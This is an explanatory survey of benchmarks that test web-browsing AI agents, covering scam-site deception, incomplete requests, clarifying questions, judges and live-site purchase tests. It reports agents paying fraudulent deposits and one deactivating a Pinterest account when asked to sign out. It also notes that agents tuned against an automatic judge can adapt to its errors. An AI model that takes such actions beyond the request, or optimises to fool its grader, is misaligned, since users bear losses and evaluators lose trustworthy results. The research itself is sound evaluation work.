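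Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or opening an investment account. The site always showed a sign of the fraud before the final payment or disclosure. One rental site, for instance, listed a $150 deposit that was payable to a private person and would not count towards the rent. Wu and colleagues counted an agent as deceived if it took the final action, even if it also warned the user.

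Six models attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites once each. Several were the cheaper models of their families, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the models with low deception rates were not simply refusing to buy anything.

Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the runs where agents were deceived, they had mentioned a specific risk before the final action. Most of the deceived agents that expressed concern gave the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. In the Lyon request, such an agent might read "under 150 euros" as permission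 to send a stranger a 140-euro deposit.

The models often had the knowledge to avoid the fraud. When Wu and colleagues asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. But the question changes the task by prompting the models to look for fraud.

The researchers got nearly the same benefit just by adding one sentence to the original request, saying that some websites may be scams and asking the agent to check before paying or sharing details. For the three models they tested this way, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to about 1%. Completion on legitimate sites fell by three points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

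These rates do not measure how likely an agent is to be cheated on the open web. The agents started on the scam sites, so they had no chance to avoid them. On about half of the sites, the researchers had added the warning sign themselves, based on how that type of fraud is known to work. A real site may hide the fraud until after payment, which would make it harder to detect. The researchers also did not test people on the same sites, so we do not know whether people would have fallen for them more or less often than the agents did.

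### Which changes hurt most

Among the changes with comparable scores, requiring an unexplained double click lowered the agents' score the most, by about half. It is also one of the least realistic changes. Some online file stores use a single click to select and a double click to open, but a checkout button almost never works that way. The result is better evidence that those agents were slow to abandon a wrong assumption than that users should expect half of their tasks to fail.

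The failed clicks on StressWeb are also unrealistically frequent. Each affected action had a 35% chance of doing nothing, which would make an ordinary website almost unusable. Pop-ups are far more common than failed clicks on real sites, and they reduced the agents' scores by about a fifth.

Rewording is the most natural of these changes, since two people rarely type the same request. Its effect ranges from almost none for leading models on τ-bench to a 43% loss of successes for finetuned CompWoB agents given reversed instructions. Even without any artificial change between runs, the share of OSWorld tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs was 12 percentage points lower than its average for a single run. A user who tries an agent only once before relying on it would not see this drop.

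Most of these experiments change one condition at a time, but in an ordinary session a hurriedly typed request, a pop-up and a slow page can occur together. If pop-ups and failed clicks reduced the StressWeb score independently, an agent facing both would keep about 68% of its score. The combined loss could be larger, because an agent closing a pop-up may not detect that its previous click had no effect.

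## Experiments with incomplete or personally worded requests

The reworded requests in the previous experiments were meant to keep the original meaning. Someone who writes a request from scratch may also leave out requirements, add new ones, or ask to see a draft first. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects an agent's results by having 44 simulated users ask for the same tasks in their own words.

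### The same task from different people

PersonaCUABench has 74 tasks from two existing benchmarks, Odysseys and REAL. In 38 of them, the agent gathers and compares information on live websites. In the other 36, it acts on replicas of real sites, for example by ordering food, booking a stay or sending an email. Every task has a fixed list of requirements.

A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played the users. For each user, it received the original instruction and a profile of 37 attributes, such as age, income, patience and eyesight, and wrote an opening request as that person might. The agent saw only the request, but it could ask the simulated user up to five questions, which were answered in character. The users fell into four groups: well-paid experts, practical people working to a deadline, young adults with little money, and retired people aged 65 to 84. Each task reached the agent in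 five versions: the original instruction and one request from each group. Nine models attempted every version in the same harness, which supplied the text of each page but no screenshots.

On information tasks, the completion score is the share of requirements met. On action tasks it is 1 if the site ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise. The simulated users also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. These are the averages over the nine models:

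| Who asked | Completion | Fully successful runs | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 47.4% | 4.04 |
| Experts | 0.504 | 27.4% | 3.59 |
| Practical users | 0.445 | 24.4% | 3.33 |
| Young adults | 0.414 | 22.9% | 3.42 |
| Older adults | 0.402 | 22.5% | 3.10 |

Average completion across the four groups fell by 36% to 0.441. Each model's completion fell by between 28% and 45%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.678 to 0.467 and GPT-6 Astra from 0.675 to 0.434. For a single model, completion differed by 0.10 to 0.13 between the best and worst user groups, almost as much as it differed between the best and worst models for a single group. The ranking of models also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on the original instructions but seventh on requests from older users, so a company that compares models on complete instructions may pick the wrong one for its customers.

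The score on the personally worded requests was 64% of the original, but this figure does not measure prompt robustness because the rewording also changed many of the tasks slightly.

### Where the points went

To find out why scores fell, Li and colleagues recorded three facts about each requirement: whether the user had raised it, whether the agent had worked on it, and whether the result met it. A lost requirement could then be one that the user never mentioned, one that the agent ignored, or one that the agent attempted and got wrong. They also checked whether the agent had stopped before the final step, such as sending or booking. Each of the 1,230 runs that scored below the same model's run on the original instruction then received one main cause:

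| Main cause | Share of runs that lost points |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the user had said and got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements that the user never raised | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own account | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something that the user had said | 2.1% |

Older users left the most unsaid. Requirements they never raised were the main cause of 22.9% of their losses, compared with 6.2% for experts. A fifth of the experts' losses were stops that they had asked for, compared with 3.5% for young adults. In tasks about professional work, all of which required an action, experts had the lowest completion of any user group, at 0.357, compared with 0.786 for the original instructions.

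One of these tasks was to hire someone on a replica of a freelancing site. The simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped. The checking program scored this zero because no offer had been sent, while the user gave it 5 out of 5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also stopped, with an unsent draft for $1,800, but the same simulated user gave it 2 out of 5 because the user still wanted the hire. The second rating is hard to defend, since the agent had done what the user asked, and this is a reason not to rely much on any single satisfaction score.

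Users were also sometimes dissatisfied with runs that had high completion scores. For example, a practical user asked for a simple dinner based on a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent met three of the four requirements, but it proposed pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, and the user gave it 2 out of 5. Among runs that met every requirement, only 62.7% of those for personal requests received the top rating, compared with 84.1% of those for the original requests.

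### How much of the loss is the agent's fault

Part of the fall in scores comes from the experiment's design. The simulated user's instructions described the original task as an expert's checklist and said that most people would never phrase a request that way. The simulated user was to name a website only if the person making the request would know and care about it. The judge still marked the agent against the full checklist, including any named websites and any pages the agent was supposed to leave open. In one run, a simulated older user asked Kimi K3 for a nearby gym, whereas the original instruction had named three businesses. The agent found a suitable gym, but the judge marked it as failing every requirement.

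Of the runs that lost points, 28.3% did so because the user asked the agent to stop or because nobody had mentioned a requirement. The true share of losses that were not the agent's fault is probably higher, because runs that missed both a requirement the user had raised and one the user had not were placed in the largest category. The published counts imply that these make up about a quarter of that category. The shares also measure runs rather than points, so a run that lost a tenth of a point counts as much as one that lost its entire score.

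Raised and unraised requirements are also hard to tell apart. Two people labelled a sample of 22 tasks and agreed only modestly with the model on whether the user had raised a requirement (κ = 0.47 and 0.20). They agreed with it much more on whether the result met the requirement (κ = 0.72 and 0.75). The first two figures are low partly because the model marked most requirements as raised, which increases the agreement expected by chance.

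Chance also affects the results, because the comparison uses one run per request. It should roughly cancel out in the average fall from 0.689 to 0.441. But the list of causes covers only the runs that went worse, so some of the 59.9% may be ordinary slips unrelated to the wording.

Experts seldom left out anything that mattered, yet agents lost more than a quarter of their original score when given the experts' requests. Requested stops explain only a fifth of the runs behind that loss. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly struggle to carry what the user said through a long series of actions. But the same agents carried the same requirements through the same websites more successfully when given the original instruction, so length alone cannot be the reason. A loosely stated requirement is easier to misread, and the category "worked on it and got it wrong" includes misreadings.

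The differences between the groups are weak evidence about real older people or real experts. They reflect how one language model portrays such people, and Li and colleagues warn against applying them to real populations. On average, a simulated user's messages clearly expressed only 15% of the profile dimensions that the researchers checked. The messages contradicted the profile in 11% of the runs, most often when an expert whose profile called for full detail asked for a brief answer. Excluding the contradictory runs does not change the average loss. Real users may well be harder to serve, because simulated customers gave more complete information at the start than 451 people did in an experiment that Li and colleagues cite.

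### Showing the profile or forcing a question

Li and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-6 Astra, with the same opening requests as before.

The first was to show the agent the user's profile. Completion fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise could be due to chance. The agent wrote longer answers for experts, who were more satisfied as a result, and shorter ones for older users. The shorter answers left out required information. Completion for older users fell by a further 0.070 on information tasks, and these users were no more satisfied.

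The second was to make the agent ask at least one question before acting. It asked an average of 2.4 questions and took 9.5 more steps per run, but completion on the personal requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks with the original instruction, completion dropped from 0.583 to 0.472. These instructions were already complete, so the simulated user had nothing useful to add and sometimes invented a requirement, such as a year for which the site had no data or a wish to confirm by message before hiring. The agent followed these invented requirements and failed the task. There were only 36 such tasks, and the drop reflects five runs that changed from success to failure and one that changed from failure to success.

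This experiment is a poor guide to how much asking questions could help with a real person. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were absent from the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Real people also change their minds and add wishes, but they do not normally choose a year at random when asked for the date of a trip.

### Removing the goal, the context or the rules

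When a simulated user rewrites a request freely, it can change several things at once. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time. Their 48 tasks, adapted from two earlier benchmarks, included setting permissions on a directory and producing a report from access logs. The agents worked with software tools and files, so the results show how they handle gaps in a request but not how well they click through websites.

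Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones. In each incomplete version, the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and sources to use) or a constraint (what the agent must not do) is either ambiguous or absent. In one task, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version without a goal names the file but does not specify what to produce.

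Five models ran in four harnesses, three times on each version, totalling 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of its rules, including rules that the request no longer mentioned. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They did this by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

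| What the request lacked | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal absent | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context absent | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint absent | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The three kinds of gap caused different problems. Without a clear goal, most runs did not finish the task. Without clear context, the agents used about 60% more tokens than on complete requests, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. When the request left out the constraint, they finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than when it was included, but violated the constraint every time.

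The researchers had given the agents tools that reach protected information or otherwise break the rules, so the agents could always take a forbidden route. An agent cannot obey a rule it has no way of knowing, so the zero is better read as a measure of how badly users need to state such rules. Suppose the traveller's employer requires staff to book through its own travel portal. An agent without that information would book on any hotel site, truthfully report success and leave the traveller unable to claim the money back.

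When a request left out a prohibition, answers would have recovered little because the agents rarely asked. They could tell when they had no goal, but nothing in a request shows that a prohibition is missing. The method assumes that an answer restores all the missing information, so its estimates depend entirely on how often an agent asked. If the agents had asked in every run, it would have credited them with the full 76.5% on every version. They asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw, so how often an agent asks also depends on its harness.

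As with PersonaCUABench, success on complete instructions was a poor predictor of success on incomplete ones. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, led on the complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete ones.

### Letting agents ask for what is missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did answer the agents' questions. LHAW is a method for turning any complete task into an incomplete one. A language model divides the request into pieces of information and deletes one or two. Several agents then attempt the shortened task to test whether the deletion matters. If they always fail, the information was critical. If they sometimes succeed, the result depends on how they guess, and if they always succeed, they can evidently infer what is missing.

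The researchers produced 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. A simulated user knew the original request, answered questions about the deleted pieces, and told the agent to use its own judgement on everything else. These are results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require outside tools. They give the share of tasks that the agent completed at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
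|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The first three models recovered more than half of the loss by asking questions. The size of the loss means little because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models could complete, which explains the scores of 100%, and made sure that half of the deletions were critical.

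The gains were much smaller on TheAgentCompany, where the five models tested improved by four to seven points. Even with the full request, they had completed between 54% and 69% of the tasks, so there was less to recover. TheAgentCompany simulates office work and includes web browsing, which makes it the closest of the three benchmarks to a web agent's job.

The answers agents received probably explain most of the difference between LHAW's results and those from PersonaCUABench's forced questions. LHAW's simulated user supplied exactly the missing information and refused to improvise. Real users' answers will fall somewhere between those in the two experiments.

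LHAW also compared deleting a detail with making it vague, and found that vague wording could be especially harmful. Given a phrase such as "the file", the agents often made a confident, wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail might prompt them to ask. In AM-BENCH, absent information did more damage than ambiguous information, but nobody answered the agents there. In estimates that allow for answers, the success rate is 36.6% when the goal is absent and 31.6% when it is ambiguous. A user who does not know a detail may therefore do better to leave it out than to describe it vaguely, provided that the agent is able and inclined to ask.

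### Research questions with details left out

A missing requirement is harder to detect when the result is a long report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web, read what they find and write an answer with citations.

The study began with two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. In 203 cases, a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the answer, and in 176 of these the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Three people are a very small sample, but these gaps came from real use.

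The researchers then had a language model create the same kinds of gap in questions from three benchmarks. For example, "NSAIDs", a class of drugs, became "pain relievers". They checked the new questions by hand and gave both the original and new versions to three agents. Removing the scope or a technical term significantly lowered the scores for most combinations of agent and benchmark, while removing a preference usually made little difference. Scores fell more when a question had several gaps.

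The cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked them would find a well-supported answer to a broader or different question. Similarly, a web shopping or booking agent might report a hotel's price and terms correctly but choose a hotel in the wrong part of town.

The agents most often showed no sign of recognising that anything was missing. When they did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, scores fell more in these runs than in runs where the agent showed no sign of recognising the gap. This does not mean that stating an assumption does harm, since agents may be more likely to recognise a gap when it is large. Users can also see a stated assumption and correct it, a benefit the scores do not measure.

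The agents also jumped between aspects of the topic more often in their searches, and more of their search terms came from neither the user's question nor the documents they had read. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training. A harness could perhaps detect such terms and prompt the agent to ask a question.

### When a question is worth its cost

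A question takes up the user's time and delays the task, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to prevent a greater loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent would guess one night for the Lyon request and be right 80% of the time. If it is wrong, the traveller needs another room at short notice, a loss of 100 euros in money and trouble. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 100 = 20 euros. Answering a question takes the traveller a minute or two, valued here at 2 euros. If asking corrects nine out of ten wrong guesses, it saves 18 euros on average, for a net gain of 16 euros.

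A question can also turn a right guess into a wrong one, as it did for some of PersonaCUABench's original instructions. Including that risk, the value of asking is

V = (1 − q)aL − qbL − c

where q is the chance that the agent's guess is right, L is the loss if the agent gets it wrong, a is the share of wrong guesses that the question corrects, b is the share of right guesses that it spoils, and c is the cost of the interruption. If the question about nights spoils 5% of right guesses, its value falls by 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 euros, to 12. For a request that is already complete, q is close to 1, so the first term disappears and asking can only do harm.

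The other gaps in the Lyon request come out differently:

- The ticket shows which station the train reaches. The agent should look it up, because a question would cost 2 euros and add nothing.
- If the traveller writes to one Ana every week and has not written to the other for years, the agent might guess correctly 98% of the time. With a loss of 20 euros for a misdirected confirmation, the expected loss is 40 cents, too little to justify an interruption.
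- If the 150 euros might cover either one night or the whole stay, the agent could first look for a hotel that satisfies both readings. It needs to ask only if there is none.

Free cancellation reduces the value of asking. If the traveller reads the confirmation in time and can change the booking at no charge, a wrong number of nights might cost only 5 euros of effort. Asking would then save 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.90 euros, less than the question costs, so the agent should book one night and clearly state that assumption. Asking becomes worthwhile again if the traveller is unlikely to read the confirmation.

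Agents can adjust how many questions they ask to suit the user's availability. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was a busy executive, and in others that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help. With the executive, it asked 124 questions across 300 attempts, and its average score on the parts of each task rose by 16.7 points. With the attentive user, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the next 142 added about 0.06 each. With two other versions of the prompt, it asked 186 and 241 questions and gained 23.3 and 23.8 points, a difference of only 0.5 points for 55 more questions.

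### Asking better questions

Extra questions stop helping partly because agents often ask the wrong ones. Across the nine models in PersonaCUABench, only 24% of the 609 questions targeted a requirement that the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said and 23% concerned no requirement. These percentages somewhat understate how well the agents chose their questions. On action tasks, many questions asked for confirmation, such as "Shall I send this?", when the user had requested a review, which is sensible even though it uncovers no new requirement.

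The agents also asked questions least often on information tasks, where nearly all the omissions occurred. On these tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked anything in more than 5% of the runs with personal requests (23.0% and 11.8%). When agents did ask about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when the original instruction stated them.

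A user may also be unable to answer a clarifying question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with incomplete bug reports. A model could ask questions before a separate coding agent began work, and a simulated user answered from the complete report. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. People can usually supply an error message or a version number, but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run.

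| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

The researchers trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask for useful information that a user could plausibly have. It matched GPT-5 while asking about two fewer questions. The 1.2-point difference between them is three faults out of 250, which is not evidence that CLARITI is better. GPT-5 nano asked as many questions as GPT-5 but gained only about half as much. When the researchers trained CLARITI without considering whether users could answer its questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing.

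On a travel site, asking "Do you need a flexible rate under the hotel's advance-purchase policy?" may be as useless as asking about internal components. The agent could get much the same information by asking "Could your plans still change after Friday?", which the traveller can answer.

### Training an agent to judge the value of a question

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate what is in effect the value V from the calculation above. They define the value of a question as the agent's average result if it asks first, minus its average result if it carries on as it otherwise would. Their example is a choice between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but could not affect the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle it.

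The training repeats four steps:

1. It pauses a conversation at some point and makes several copies. In some, the agent asks a particular question, and in others it continues in its own way.
2. It compares the average results, which gives a measured value for that question at that point.
3. A small second model, the controller, learns to predict these values from the conversation.
4. The agent itself learns from the same runs which questions to ask and how to use the answers.

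The measurements have to be repeated because the value of a question depends on the agent. The value falls as the agent learns to make better guesses and rises as it learns to use answers properly. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a set of travel-planning tasks, success rose from 26.7% without training to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method. The model also correctly told incomplete requests from complete ones 84.0% of the time, up from 65.7% before training. On simulated customer service, CLEAT's lead over the best alternative was small and could be due to chance. It scored 35.0% against 33.3% for an airline and 24.9% against 24.2% for a telecoms company.

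Without the controller choosing questions, the trained agent still reached 59.5% on the travel tasks, so the training had improved the agent's own behaviour. In another variation, the researchers chose practice questions by how much an answer would reveal about the user, ignoring whether it would improve the result. Scores on the airline and telecoms tasks then fell below those from practice without such guidance. The agents had a limited number of turns, and informative questions may have used up turns they needed for the task.

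CLEAT can choose only from a list of questions that other software prepares, so it cannot ask about a gap that the list does not cover. Its training also depends on replaying a conversation from the same point many times, which is easy with a simulated user but hardly possible with a person. On one set of incomplete requests, the trained agent resolved every missing point in only 35% of cases.

### Step-by-step directions

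Users can also make a request more precise by telling the agent where to click. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested eight models on 28 live websites, using security and privacy tasks such as refusing cookies, limiting data sharing or ending old login sessions. The agents attempted 200 combinations of a task and a starting state, with and without directions to the right setting.

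Directions hardly helped the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, which succeeded in 84.5% of cases with them and 82.5% without, a difference of four cases. All eight models did worse without directions, and the smaller ones declined the most. Gemini-2.5-Flash's success rate dropped by 16.5%.

Directions save the agent from exploring the site but do not change what the user wants. A request to turn off all optional cookies fully specifies the desired result, even if it does not say which menu to open. This explains why a strong model can do almost as well without directions here, while GPT-6 Astra lost over a third of its score in PersonaCUABench, where the requirements themselves became looser or disappeared. Users of the strongest models can probably leave out descriptions of menus and concentrate on dates, limits and prohibitions. With a weaker model, they may need to supply both, which requires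 knowing the site well enough to give directions.

An agent that can find a setting must also recognise what state it is in. Many of the models failed more than 45% of the tasks that involved an on-off switch, and they tended to act even when the setting was already as the user wanted it. An agent told exactly how to reach the cookie settings could still turn tracking back on. In another run, Ramesh and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to sign out of Pinterest, and it deactivated the account.

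## Tests on live websites

On a live website, an agent must handle real prices, pop-ups, logins and defences against automated visitors all at once. A tester can rarely tell which of these caused a failure, but the results should be closer to what a user would experience. Even so, scores published in 2025 and 2026 for live sites range from 1% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks, the harness and the judge.

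### The benchmark that deflated earlier scores

By early 2025, OpenAI and the start-up Browser Use had each reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, whose 643 tasks cover only 15 live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the test was too easy and built a crude agent that could only type a query into Google and open a result. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, so about half of them required hardly any use of the websites. WebVoyager's automatic judge also accepted many failed runs because it read each agent's final answer, which often contained invented details.

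Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. They adapted many tasks from Mind2Web, but 47% of the 650 older tasks they checked were impossible or had outdated solutions. They also left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Each task starts on a given website, and they told agents not to use Google. The crude search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks.

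At least two people graded every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%. Among these four, SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did at least as well as the other three, including Browser Use at 30.0%.

More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters or sorting. Operator often overlooked a number or date in the request, or set the wrong range. An agent with this weakness could complete every page of the Lyon booking and still choose a room for 180 euros.

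### From 61% to 97%

The highest reported score on Online-Mind2Web is now 97%. Müller reports it in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* for the commercial agent of Browser Use, the company he runs. He also lists a score of 93% for GPT-5.4, as measured by OpenAI. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues measured 86.7% for GPT-5.4 and 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 in their own harness. In all these cases, the developers of the agent or harness also ran the test.

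Independent results are much lower, but also older. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 22 combinations of model and harness, and the best, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, completed 42.3% of the tasks. The same model completed 32.0% in Browser Use's harness, according to the leaderboard's page *Online Mind2Web*. The leaderboard has stopped adding new models, so it cannot be used to check the claims for 2026.

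Even lists of other companies' scores disagree. Müller gives the agent TinyFish 81%, while the tracker of Steel.dev, another vendor, gives it 90%.

### How the judge affects the score

Xue and colleagues also developed an automatic judge, WebJudge, because people can't grade every version of every agent. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the requirements in the request.
2. It describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The judge keeps only the relevant ones, since a long run can produce more than a hundred.
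3. It decides from the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, which might contain invented claims. This makes WebJudge harder to fool, but an agent could still pass if it opens the right page and then tells the user the wrong price.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates were off by an average of only 3.8 points because some of its errors cancelled out. WebJudge scored Operator at 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o, while people scored it at 61.3%.

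The choice of judge can also change which agent looks better. Steel.dev lists these scores from the company Yutori, which makes Navigator:

| Agent | Graded by people | Graded by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Claude 4.5 ranks last when humans grade the results and second when WebJudge does. The OSU NLP Group, which created the benchmark, therefore keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading.

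Müller reasonably argues that a judge that relies on screenshots is unsuitable for newer agents. Many write code that reads data directly from a page, so a correct result may never appear in a screenshot and the judge may treat it as invented. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by telling their agent to save screenshots at important points, but the agent then chooses part of the evidence used to grade it.

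Browser Use replaced WebJudge with its own judge, an agent built with Anthropic's software. Müller writes that the company aligned it with human judges but gives no agreement rate. The company also used this judge to improve its web agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly tested the web agent and revised it based on the results. According to Müller, Claude Code had access only to training tasks, and he rejected many changes that helped with just one task. But an agent developed this way can also adapt to the judge's mistakes.

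At 97%, the agent would have failed only nine of the 300 tasks. A judge as error-prone as WebJudge would give the wrong verdict on about 43 tasks, too many to distinguish an agent with nine failures from one with 20. Human grading would be more convincing, and Careerflow offers it for $3,500 per full set (*Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*). Browser Use has published its results and judgments for others to check, but until someone does, the 97% isn't comparable with Operator's 61.3%.

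Programmatic checks are not always more accurate than human judgment. In one sample of runs on WebArena's replicated sites, Claude 3.7's success rate was 30.8% according to the official checks and 55.1% according to human evaluators.

### Testing a purchase without making it

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks only require finding something. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested state-changing tasks: 153 everyday purchases, bookings, job applications and similar jobs on 144 live sites. The agents received the details of an invented user, including a CV, an email account and a fake payment card. To prevent real orders, the researchers used the following method:

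1. A person completes the task in the test browser and identifies the final request, the message from the browser that would place the order or submit the application.
2. During the agent's run, software monitors the messages that the browser sends. Searches, logins and page loads reach the website as usual.
3. When a message matches the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website.
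4. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the agent's run and the saved contents with the person's run, then passes or fails the agent.

The software blocked the right request in all 153 human runs and never blocked ordinary navigation. The researchers left out tasks they could not make safe by blocking one request, such as some subscriptions and changes to account settings. The protection also covers only the task's own site. In one run, an agent that was supposed to submit a rental application on the property site Zillow turned instead to a contact message on a different site. The researchers reviewed 464 suspicious messages that the software had let through and found none that completed an irreversible action.

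All eight models ran in the same harness:

| Model | Tasks completed | Median number of browser actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and no task was completed by all eight. GPT-5.4's score is a poor measure of how well it can shop, because it gave up without loading a page in at least half of its runs. The same model completed most of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in the harness that Lu and colleagues built.

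"Completed" also overstates what some of these runs achieved. The success rates add up to 215 successful runs, but the software blocked a final request in only 111, so at least 104 successful runs ended before the agent sent that request. This can happen because the judge's rules pass an agent that does everything correctly up to, for example, a phone verification step. Some of those runs might have gone through with a real phone number, but the test can't confirm it.

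Zhang and colleagues also had people grade the runs of two models. For Sonnet, the people agreed with the judge on 93% of tasks, so the judge does not seem to have favoured its own model. For GPT-5.4, they agreed on 85%, but the judge and the people did not pass any of the same runs. The judge passed 10 and the people passed 13 others, which accounts for all 23 disagreements.

An agent can send the right type of final request and still fail the task because the request's contents are wrong. For example, a request to book the Lyon hotel for the wrong night goes to the same address as one for the right night. On a newer set of 130 tasks, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard shows an agent that sent the right type of final request in 63 tasks but the right contents in only 24.

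### What stopped the agents

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failures. Defences against automated visitors contributed to eight, the agent stopped before the final step in seven, and it got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five. It chose the wrong version of a product in four.

One of the cases classified as stopping early is doubtful. Sonnet had put a cleanser and a serum in a cosmetics shop's basket and was typing the delivery address when the run ended mid-word. The shop's page had just sent a draft order with an empty address field, and this draft matched the request that the test software was set to detect. Since a match can end a run, the test may have cut the agent off.

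The judge could also rely too heavily on the person's solution. In another run, the request was for a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets". Sonnet chose a box of 20, but the researchers list this as the wrong product because the person had ordered two boxes of ten. The run would have failed anyway, because the agent never sent a valid order.

The websites' defences against bots were a more common obstacle. On Zillow, GLM-5 had to press and hold a button in a dialog to show that it was human. It tried several times and correctly identified the dialog's purpose, then went to another rental site, where it submitted nothing. The agents were easy to recognise as automated because they left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for a person, and did not move the mouse continuously across the page.

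If such defences account for the same share of all of Sonnet's failures as in the sample, excluding the affected tasks would raise its score from 33% to about 42%. This rough estimate suggests that most of its failures have other causes.

### Long tasks across several sites

*Odysseys* tests longer tasks, though mostly without purchases or submitted forms. Its 200 tasks are based largely on web users' descriptions of their browsing. An easy one is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a shop has a certain pot in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher part. A hard one is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, transport, accommodation and places to eat. The instructions average 272 words and usually name the sites to use, so they are much more specific than an ordinary user's request.

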